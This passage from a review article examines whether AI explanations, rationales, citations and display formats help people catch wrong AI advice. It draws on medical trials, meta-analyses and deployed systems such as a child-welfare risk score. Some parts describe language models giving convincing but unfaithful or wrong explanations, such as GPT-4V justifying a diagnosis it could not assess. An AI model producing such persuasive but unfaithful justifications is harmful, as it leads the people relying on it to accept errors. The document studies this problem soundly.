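The explanation of the verdict made people slightly more willing to accept both right and wrong verdicts, but no better or worse at telling them apart. The explanation of certainty made people slightly less willing to accept verdicts. These differences were all small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that either explanation helped or harmed.

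Explanations reduced how much workers read. Just over half of workers with an explanation opened every document, compared with more than four-fifths of those without. Workers with explanations still caught about as many errors, so they may have learned enough from the explanation or from a single document. Workers who trusted the AI more said they used the explanations more and the documents less.

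Warren and colleagues credit the documents with helping people judge the AI's output. This is plausible because workers reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. But every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how many errors workers would have caught without them. Workers could also decline a verdict without knowing what was wrong with it, whereas a doctor eventually has to choose a treatment.

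The researchers removed the names of the sources so that familiar names would not sway people. Some workers tried to guess a document's reliability from its style, and put more trust in documents with statistics. Reading a document is therefore not always an independent check of its truth. A clinician would want to know whether a figure came from a large trial or a manufacturer's leaflet.

### A link that nobody opens

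People don't always read the documents they are given. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which participants overrelied less on answers that listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of workers opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none.

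The layout probably explains some of the difference. Warren's documents opened beside the claim, while Kim's were links to outside websites. The tasks also differed. People in Warren's pilot sessions had read the documents and ignored the AI, so the team made the task harder to do by reading alone. They added a five-minute limit and asked participants to decide whether to use the AI's verdict, rather than whether the claim was true.

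If most of Kim's participants never opened a source, the benefit may have come partly from how the links looked. Warren and colleagues suggest that people responded to the credibility of the websites, which Kim's team had checked for accuracy. In ordinary use, a respectable link could instead mislead people, because citations often don't support the whole claim beside them.

Inconsistencies were a more direct clue. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that people relied less on wrong answers, specifically, when the explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction means that at least one of the statements is false, and the reader can spot it without consulting another source. But a wrong explanation may contain no contradiction, and readers may lose this clue as models get better at writing coherent text.

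The MIT Solve evaluators also always had the evidence on screen, because they could read the full applications. Yet rationales seem to have made them accept more wrong rejections. They had half as much time per case as Warren's workers, and often had to judge a startup's promise, which they couldn't settle by checking a passage. This fits both the verification argument and the cost-benefit argument, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered.

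### Explanations that point to the evidence

An explanation can make checking easier by citing the specific fact it depends on. In the quiz tournament run by Gor and colleagues, explanations that cited specific clues in the question were associated with 12% more switching away from wrong answers. In one round, an AI agent agreed with the players' answer and stated 95% confidence, while another offered a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second agent's citation of the question's actual wording and switched to its answer, which was correct.

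The researchers compared the features of explanations that predicted whether the AI was right with those that predicted whether people chose its answer. An automated rating of how well the explanation reflected an understanding of the question predicted correctness best, at 76% accuracy. People's choices followed more superficial features, such as the presence of quotations (70%) and similar wording (66%). Grounding in the evidence was the only feature near the top of both lists, so it is a promising one for developers to encourage.

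It is less certain that grounding causes better decisions. The agents wrote their own explanations, so the agents that cited clues may have been better or had easier questions. Teams also named an explanation as their reason in only 4.4% of decisions. They most often followed agreement between the AI agents (54.8%) or their own knowledge (35.0%).

Agreement was often a useful signal, but it could also reinforce an error. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. This resembles the used-car experiment, except that the tournament's agents had different builders, so their agreement was some evidence that an answer was right.

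### Convincing errors and arguments for the other side

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 80 crowdworkers checked claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the group with explanations worked faster. However, people relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing both the explanation and the passages was no better than showing the passages alone.

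Si and colleagues also had the model argue both for and against a claim. Readers then relied less on wrong explanations, but they were not significantly more accurate than people using the search results. A reader who has seen two fluent arguments still needs evidence to decide between them.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a similar trade-off among people who knew that an AI was right most of the time. Arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, but brought no overall advantage. When an AI is usually right, a small loss of accuracy on its right answers can cancel a larger gain on its wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and two-sided arguments help people reject an additional 8% of its wrong answers. They would make 1.6 more correct decisions per 100 cases, but rejecting an additional 2% of its right answers would cancel that gain.

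In a second study in the same paper, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. People who start from an AI's answer may search for support and find it. Links alone may therefore not produce independent checks, since someone can open several documents and read only the passages that agree with the AI.

Another possibility is to leave out the recommendation. Under a proposal called Evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each option, and the person draws her own conclusion. She would have no verdict to defer to, but she would also lose the information in the AI's overall judgement, which is often better than her own. The MIT Solve researchers propose testing a compromise in which the AI lists reasons both to accept and to reject an application. As noted earlier, counter-arguments helped most when users'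 trust was high, and less when they appeared every time, which suggests that such a display should be selective.

### Experts, players and crowdworkers

Among these studies, only the MIT Solve experiment tested people on decisions from their own work. Of its 228 evaluators, 72 were experts and 156 were students, although Wright's article describes them all as experienced. Gor's quiz players averaged more than three years of competitive experience but had no professional responsibility for the answers. Warren and Si used crowdworkers.

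Experiments with crowdworkers can test whether a display makes an answer easier to check for someone with time and no special knowledge, but not whether a specialist would spot a false statement that crowdworkers miss. According to the information argument, a specialist should. If a cardiologist reads that a drug slows the heart when it actually speeds it up, she has grounds to reject the advice, while a layperson has only the text to go on.

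The startup experiment is a weak test of that idea. Its experts knew what MIT Solve looks for, but GPT-4's most persuasive rationales concerned matters of opinion, so there was often no false fact to find. The experts' deference is good evidence that a plausible judgement can sway even professionals, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a rationale containing a clear clinical error.

The more hopeful results for documents have the opposite weakness, because they come from paid volunteers reading two documents about a self-contained claim. A doctor knows more than they do, but she may have only the time between appointments to decide whether a guideline applies to a patient with three other illnesses.

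## Trials that compare formats, and reviews that pool them

Experiments that each test a single kind of disclosure are hard to compare, because their tasks, users and AI accuracy differ. Heat maps helped factory workers find faults on circuit boards, and written explanations helped students with law questions, but neither result shows which format a doctor should get. A fairer test would give similar people the same cases and the same advice, and vary only the disclosure. Three trials with medical tasks come close to this, but their findings on written reasoning seem to conflict. It misled lay people more than any other format in one trial, helped radiologists more than any other format in another, and made doctors and medical students worse at rejecting wrong advice in the third.

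### Four formats for lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on skin disease. The study began as a preprint, and Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026, as Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each classified 12 photographs as showing either a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right on ten of the 12 for every participant.

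One group saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The others saw a heat map, three similar photographs or a written explanation. The preprint gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between people's unaided answers and their answers with the AI:

| Format | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
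| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so a fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong means people accepted more wrong advice. Each format in the table increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice more than the one above it. With the written explanation, people accepted right advice 4.8 percentage points more often than with the bare answer, and wrong advice 6.5 points more often. They were deferring more to the AI, which still produced the largest overall gain because the AI was right five times in six. The differences between formats are fairly uncertain. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between them, and the extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was only just significant (p = 0.035).

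In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that a wrong model hurt performance more than a right one helped. This is true of every row, but part of the difference is arithmetic, because a person who is right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 points from right advice and lose up to 70 from wrong advice.

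A specialised image network made the diagnosis, and the researchers then gave the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. They told it to explain the diagnosis, listing only criteria it was certain of and adding nothing else. GPT-4V had no option to disagree, and it had no information about how the network reached the diagnosis, so its text could not faithfully describe the network's reasoning. When the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V cited asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and this mole was slightly asymmetrical. Xu and colleagues found few invented features in the explanations, but many that were only partly present or hard to see.

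The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. The experiment is therefore good evidence about one-sided justifications, but weaker evidence about text that includes evidence against a diagnosis. The similar photographs were also one-sided, because all three carried the label the AI had chosen, and they produced the second-largest increase in deference.

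Lay people were also poor judges of an explanation's quality. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and the researchers compared the formats using only low-rated explanations from cases where the AI was right. People's accuracy improved about 12 points more with a poor text than with a poor heat map, and about 9 points more than with poorly chosen similar photographs. The AI's answer was correct in these cases, but the text gave people little reason to accept it.

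### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without any patient history. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and its advice raised this by 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points at most, whatever the format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, and Zewe reports that the clinicians caught those errors.

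The data can't support that conclusion, partly because the accuracy of physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can fall by at most 11.5 points. Even if the AI's errors had eliminated all their correct answers, their accuracy would have fallen less than that of lay people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score.

The task also hides overreliance. Suppose a patient has pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash. A physician first writes "psoriasis", then changes her answer to Lyme disease because the AI suggests it. She has accepted wrong advice, but her accuracy is zero before and after. Accuracy would show how often people accepted the AI's errors if there were two possible answers, but not when there are hundreds of possible diagnoses. The preprint reports only accuracy, not how often physicians agreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

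Another measure has a similar flaw. The researchers call participants "deferential" if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, but each participant saw only about two such cases. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting both wrong without ever looking at the AI. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, whose share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher than the physicians'. This is a better comparison than the one with lay people, who had a much easier task, but knowing less dermatology would also make students count as deferential more often.

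The physicians' clearest problem was that they relied on the AI too little. Its answer was right in about four cases out of five, but they ranked the right diagnosis first in only about a third. They included it among their three diagnoses in about 60% of cases, up from 16% without the AI, so many evidently added the AI's suggestion without ranking it first, which is a reasonable way to treat advice that they couldn't check from a photograph.

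Physicians gained most from the bare answer (about 26 points) and least from the written explanation (about 18). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points in favour of the bare answer to 4 points in favour of the explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports the opposite result from a separate experiment. The 76 dermatologists in it were right 82.7% of the time with explanations and 79.9% with plain AI support, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

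One finding does favour written explanations. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with these explanations (correlation 0.49) than with no AI (0.08). A doctor who is less sure when she is wrong is more likely to ask a colleague. The published p-value implies that the higher correlation comes from only about 26 physicians, so the finding needs to be replicated.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

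In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion about written reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a plain answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing each diagnosis in their own words.

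The radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those with the plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. They also recorded how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, which allows a direct test of that claim.

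| Format | Model right | Follows right advice | Rejects wrong advice | Gain over no AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 81.2–90.1% | 69.4–75.0% | 5.0 |
| Ranked list (first entry) | 65% | 75.0–87.7% | 20.0–36.7% | 2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 69.6% | 12.2 |

Each range covers cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones. With reasoning, the model never gave a correct explanation for a wrong diagnosis, so there is only one figure.

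Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the plain answer. They rejected it far more often than those who saw the ranked list, and the claim about catching errors depends on that comparison. The group sizes imply that the plain-answer group followed about 89% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, and the reasoning group about 92% and 30%. On the bell-curve model, d′ rises from 1.8 to 1.9, a difference chance could easily produce, and c falls from −0.3 to −0.5.

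The 7.2-point advantage over the plain answer has a simpler explanation:

1. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. One more right answer in 20, followed 89% of the time, is worth 0.05 × 0.89, or about 4.4 points.
2. Radiologists followed right advice about 3.5 points more often when it came with reasoning. Over the 80% of cases where the advice was right, that is worth 0.8 × 3.5, or about 2.8 points.

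Together these account for the whole 7.2-point advantage. The estimate is rough because some radiologists would have solved the extra case without help. But it suggests that asking a model to reason helps mainly by improving its advice, and a hospital could get that benefit without showing the reasoning.

Another result counts against the idea that the radiologists used the reasoning as a check. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained mistakes, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. In the other two formats, mistakes in the explanation went with lower agreement. The radiologists may have recognised the diagnosis as correct and ignored the mistakes, which would be good judgement, but it would also mean they did not rely on the reasoning.

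Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways to remove the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. Reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, but the advantage disappeared when they compared only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Those cases can't settle the question, because GPT-4 was almost certainly right on all of them, which left no errors to catch. The reported percentages fit a set of eight cases, on which accuracy was 90% with the plain answer, 94% with reasoning and 96% with the ranked list.

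The ranked list did poorly even though the right diagnosis was first in 13 cases and second in another three. When the first entry was wrong, radiologists usually chose it anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. The list's errors may also have been harder to spot. For a patient whose eye melanoma had spread to her liver and spine, the list began with "metastatic carcinoma", a different type of cancer that has spread, while the other two formats named melanoma. An error this close to the right diagnosis is easier to accept than an obvious one. Because the errors differed between formats, the trial can't separate the effect of using a list from the effect of its contents.

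### Correct explanations of wrong advice

An explanation can describe the patient accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. It might correctly locate a real shadow in the lung, for example, but attribute it to the wrong disease. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) measured the correctness of the AI's suggestions and of its explanations separately. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. The AI suggested one finding for each X-ray and was right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. Three radiologists scored how much of each explanation's content was correct.

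The researchers divided the explanations at the middle score, which gives four combinations:

| | Explanation scores high | Explanation scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Supports a good decision (a correct suggestion of pneumonia) | Casts doubt on good advice (a correct suggestion that the patient had inhaled food or fluid) |
| Advice is wrong | Lends support to an error (a mistaken suggestion of bleeding in the lung) | Gives the error away (a mistaken suggestion of a partly collapsed lung) |

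Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were less accurate than those who saw heat maps (by 6.2 points) or both (by 7.3 points). When the text scored high and the advice was wrong, they were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. They agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases when it gave only text, versus an average of 63.8% for the other formats.

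The doctors and students also responded less to the quality of a text than to that of a heat map. A bad heat map made them doubt the AI, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. A bad text had less effect in both cases. Even so, participants ranked text as the best format and heat maps as the worst. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same network made all the diagnoses.

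Text and heat map together worked best when the explanation's quality matched the advice, meaning a good explanation of right advice or a bad explanation of wrong advice. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. A doctor doesn't know which of the four combinations she is looking at, so she can't use only the helpful ones. A developer has more influence, because explanations are most useful if they get visibly worse when the diagnosis is wrong, and improving them separately from the diagnosis, as in the insulin study, may remove that warning.

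The significant results come from comparing many subsets of the data, and some have p-values only just below 0.05, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. But as in the other two trials, written reasoning did not clearly help people reject more wrong advice than they would have with no explanation. The apparent disagreement about reasoning comes mostly from measuring overall accuracy, which rises when people defer more to an AI that is good enough.

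### Answering before or after the AI

If formats mainly change how much experts defer to the AI, changing when they see its recommendation might protect independent judgement better. A doctor who has to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's forms her own opinion first, and can then see exactly where the two diagnoses differ. But she may also defend her first answer against good advice.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to give a first answer either alone or with the AI's advice. Everyone then answered again, with the advice shown to those who had answered alone and hidden from those who had already seen it. Final accuracy differed between the groups by half a point among lay people (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6) and two points among physicians (−9.1 to 5.0).

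The abstract nevertheless states that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and the researchers call their findings "clear evidence" for letting the human answer first. Their evidence is that the share of deferential participants was higher when the AI answered first. Among lay people the share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians with written explanations it was 19 points higher, but on the measure that counts most physicians as deferential whether or not they look at the AI. This experiment therefore offers little support for the recommendation, though the recommendation may be right.

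Other medical evidence is mixed. In Pesapane's mammography study, it made little difference whether the AI's recommendation came before or after the clinician's own judgment. Only one of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed compared the two orders, and clinicians in it performed better when the recommendation came first. We would expect this if the AI was usually right and clinicians who had already decided were reluctant to change their minds.

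*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, is the best-known experiment on making people think first. It asked 199 online participants to choose a replacement ingredient that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or click to request it. These three obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance compared with immediate display.

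Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't. The main comparison combined the three obstacles, so it shows that some obstacle before the advice can help, but not that committing to an answer is the best kind. The task also wasn't professional work. A doctor who is annoyed by an extra step a hundred times a day may learn to get past it by entering a quick guess, which would commit her to an answer without an independent check.

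### What the reviews count

Pooling many studies should give firmer answers than any single trial. The largest meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published in 2024, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expresses each result as

g = (score of human and AI together − score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

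with a small correction for sample size. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. People working with an AI therefore did somewhat worse than the better of the two would have done alone. They did do better than people without AI, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decisions, as opposed to tasks such as writing, and in experiments where the AI was better than the person. In experiments where the person was better, the combination tended to beat both.

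Neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This pooled result is the most relevant to disclosures, and it is discouraging, but it comes from comparing whole experiments that also differ in many other ways. Explanations that help with some tasks and do harm in others could average out to no effect. The search for studies ended in June 2023, before most of the experiments with language models' explanations. Overall performance also doesn't show how often people rejected wrong advice.

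Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* that a more recent analysis of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion about medicine. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but it was uncommon for the two together to do better than either alone.

Reviews that focus on explanations mostly count studies instead of averaging their results. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that tested how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. These counts are hard to interpret because "no effect" often means that a study was too small to detect one. If explanations gave a modest benefit that each study had a 30% chance of detecting, about four of the 13 would report an improvement and the other nine would report no effect. The two declines suggest that the effect itself varies. In three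 studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong.

Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, and 121 (86%) reported positive findings. They warn against reading this as an estimate of how well such collaboration works, since a finding could be positive because clinicians were more accurate, saved time or liked the system. Of 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better understanding and accuracy. Twenty-two, including some of those 38, found that the format mattered and that some formats added to users' mental workload or encouraged overreliance.

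Ud Din and colleagues come closest to asking whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. They sorted their 51 studies of medical imaging by what each had measured directly:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
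| Safety, including acceptance of wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

Safety is the outcome that matters most for an independent check, but it had the worst results and the fewest studies measured it. Two of the six studies that did found harm. In one, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions even on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

The row on decisions is also more favourable than it should be. It includes the study of 35 neurosurgeons among its positive results, but almost all of their gain came from the AI's grade rather than the heat map, as Ud Din and colleagues point out elsewhere in the review. A study can therefore count in favour of explanations even when the benefit came from the AI's advice.

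The review's most hopeful conclusion is that example-based explanations prevent overreliance better than heat maps do. The largest study behind it compared counterfactual images with heat maps among 118 people, and the counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But those people were not experts, and satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people catch errors. The two safety studies with positive results had 10 and 16 clinicians. One showed evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar cases instead of a heat map. Both designs could plausibly work because they make the reader compare alternatives, but 26 people are too few to establish that they do work.

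The review had to exclude the largest experiment of its kind that its search found, because researchers had drawn the explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced their overreliance on wrong suggestions. Who drew a heat map hardly matters for judging how readers use it, so this experiment is probably better evidence than most of the studies the review includes.

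### Too few people, and too many errors

The median study in the imaging review had ten clinicians. The reviewers judged 31 studies to be at high risk of bias and eight at low risk. They did not attempt a meta-analysis because the studies differed so much in their tasks, designs and measures. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 participants and excluded 222 studies for having too few.

Even 30 is small, because only cases where the AI is wrong show whether people can catch its errors. Suppose one format leads doctors to reject 60% of wrong advice and another 70%. An experiment needs about 350 judgements of wrong advice per format to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten and each doctor reads 20 cases, each doctor supplies two such judgements, so the experiment needs about 175 doctors per format. It would need more in practice, because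 judgements by the same doctor, or about the same scan, tend to be similar.

Spitzer's trial, one of the larger ones, compared 23 radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning with 24 who saw the plain answer. The two groups made 92 and 120 judgements of wrong advice respectively, enough to detect a difference of about 18 percentage points but not one of 10. The trial found that reasoning did not help radiologists reject errors, but this result is compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The judgements also covered only four or five errors in each group. Having more radiologists read the same cases would make the result more precise for those errors, but would not show whether it applies to others.

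Researchers often deal with this by making the AI wrong more often. If it is wrong in half the cases, 35 doctors per format are enough. But this can make the wrong format look best. In Xu's trial with lay people, the AI was right 83% of the time and the written explanation gave the best overall result. If the AI had been right half the time and people had responded in the same way, the written explanation would have given the worst result of the four formats, a loss of 3.9 points compared with about 3 for each of the others.

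People would probably respond differently, too. Someone who notices that an AI is wrong every other time will start to examine its advice, whereas a radiologist whose system is wrong once in 50 cases has little reason to. Experiments with many errors may therefore exaggerate how often professionals reject wrong advice in daily work. They may also exaggerate how much harm overreliance does there, because professionals see fewer errors. Reporting the two rates separately solves the arithmetic part of the problem, since a hospital can combine them with its own system's accuracy. It doesn't correct for changes in alertness, which researchers can measure only when errors are as rare as in real use.

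## What happens in workplaces that use these systems

At work, professionals can often check AI advice against things that most experiments leave out, such as older scans, case files and the person the decision is about. They may also have many other cases to finish that day, and they are accountable for the result. Researchers who study deployed systems can observe these conditions, but they seldom know which recommendations were right.

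### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a US teaching hospital for ten months. They observed more than 500 hours of work, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. Three departments used AI, for lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age (how mature a child's skeleton is). Radiologists in all three formed their own view before looking at the AI's result. The two differed in most cases, and none of the systems explained its output.

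| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | Circles on a CT scan | Shapes on a mammogram | An age in years and months |
| Main difficulty for the doctor | Finding every nodule | Judging whether a spot is malignant | Matching an X-ray to a textbook image |
| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigated it, and often changed the diagnosis | Dismissed it after a glance | Looked again, and rarely changed the diagnosis |

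When the AI circled a spot that a lung radiologist had not noted, she checked it in several ways:

1. She zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan. A blood vessel continues from slice to slice, while a nodule ends abruptly.
2. She changed the contrast to examine the spot's size, shape and density.
3. She opened older scans to see whether the spot had changed.
4. She then rejected the AI's mark, accepted it, or combined it with her own view.

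One radiologist saw three circles he had not expected, rejected one, and added the nodules marked by the other two to his report. Another recognised two circles as bits of protruding bone. These checks were independent because the circles showed only where to look, and the radiologists based their judgments on the scan itself. The circuit-board inspectors used their heat maps in much the same way.

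The breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients a day, spending under three minutes per patient. After years of seeing marks on harmless tissue, they had concluded that a closer look wasn't worth the time, as the cost-benefit model would predict. Being shown a spot's location also helped them less, because they found judging a spot harder than finding it.

The bone-age radiologists had almost nothing new to examine. Their textbook had one standard image for each year of age, but the AI gave answers such as 11 years 8 months. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9. When she saw that the AI's estimate was close to 10, she rechecked the same X-ray and textbook and kept her answer.

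Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the departments differed because of time pressure, how far the AI reduced the doctors' doubts, and how much other evidence the imaging offered. All three varied at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The study also didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the lung radiologists adopted false marks or whether the breast radiologists were right to ignore theirs. Still, doctors in two of the three departments mostly disregarded the AI, so the overreliance in the mammography experiments isn't universal among radiologists.

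### A faulty risk score

Call screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from government records. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to refuse it.

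A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards and found that most of those the screeners had seen were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
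| Displayed score 11–15, all others | about 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory, all | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low, and social workers' later visits support the screeners' judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low and for 15% of the rest.

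Screeners found mistaken "mandatory" labels harder to resist. They rejected 43% of them, but they also rejected 34% of all "mandatory" labels. If one label in five was wrong, they followed about 68% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguished mistaken labels from correct ones) of about 0.3. Even if half were wrong, d′ would be about 0.5. Some of the mislabeled cases may have been just below the cut-off, so investigating them was not a serious mistake.

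Besides the score, the screeners had the caller's account and direct access to the county's records, which contain hundreds of items about the people involved. Those records still held the history that the fault had hidden from the model. If the information argument is right, a check should work best in this situation, because the person has evidence that the model lacks. De-Arteaga and colleagues can't tell how much the call helped the screeners and how much the records did.

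The software gave no reasons and didn't list the inputs it had used. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such a list might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records, much as the written rationales seem to have done in the startup competition. The screeners had also learned the job before the score existed, and people who have always worked with a score may be less able to manage without it.

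Some of the apparent error-catching in this study may be competent work that the score didn't influence. A screener who decided from the call and the records alone would also investigate more of the families whose scores were too low. The screeners did not ignore the score altogether, because they investigated 71% of the highest-risk calls after its introduction, up from 58% before. A "wrong" score here also means one that differs from the recalculated score, which could itself misstate a child's risk.

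People don't always correct errors in the same direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. The call screeners, by contrast, mostly corrected scores that were too low.

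### Alerts and drafts

Hospitals have many records of how staff respond to AI, but the usual measures don't separate good responses from bad ones. Strong and colleagues describe a study of an AI system that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study measured how often staff acted on alerts, how often they started the treatment protocol, and deaths from sepsis, adjusted for risk.

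The first of these can be the same for very different kinds of checking. Suppose two wards each receive 100 alerts, of which 30 are right:

| | Right alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | All alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 28 of 30 | 12 of 70 | 40 of 100 |
| Ward B | 12 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 40 of 100 |

Counting the actions staff take would give the same rating to ward A, where they check the alerts well, and ward B, where their checks are no better than chance. Deaths matter more than these counts, but staffing, treatment and the mix of patients also affect how many patients die.

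AI that drafts text or billing codes raises a similar problem. In fieldwork that Strong and colleagues cite, hospital coding specialists treated the software's codes as a "rough draft" to check and correct, and kept full responsibility for the result, which resembles the lung radiologists' approach. But only four of the 11 studies of administrative work in the review compared the output with a correct answer. An evaluation of an AI scribe in primary care measured the time clinicians saved on notes, but a doctor can save time either because the draft is good or because she signs it without reading it.

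### Medicare's AI pilot

Insurance review adds a financial interest. In January 2026 Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there who want to be sure that Medicare will pay for certain treatments, such as spinal steroid injections, must seek approval in advance. Private companies assess the requests with AI, and a clinician must review every denial.

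The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the pilot. According to EFF, the first batch shows that Medicare pays the companies for requests they deny, unless an appeal reverses the denial. Poor scores for accuracy and timeliness cut that pay by only 5–10%. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Medicare chose the pilot's treatments partly because it suspected waste and fraud, so high denial rates don't prove that the denials were wrong.

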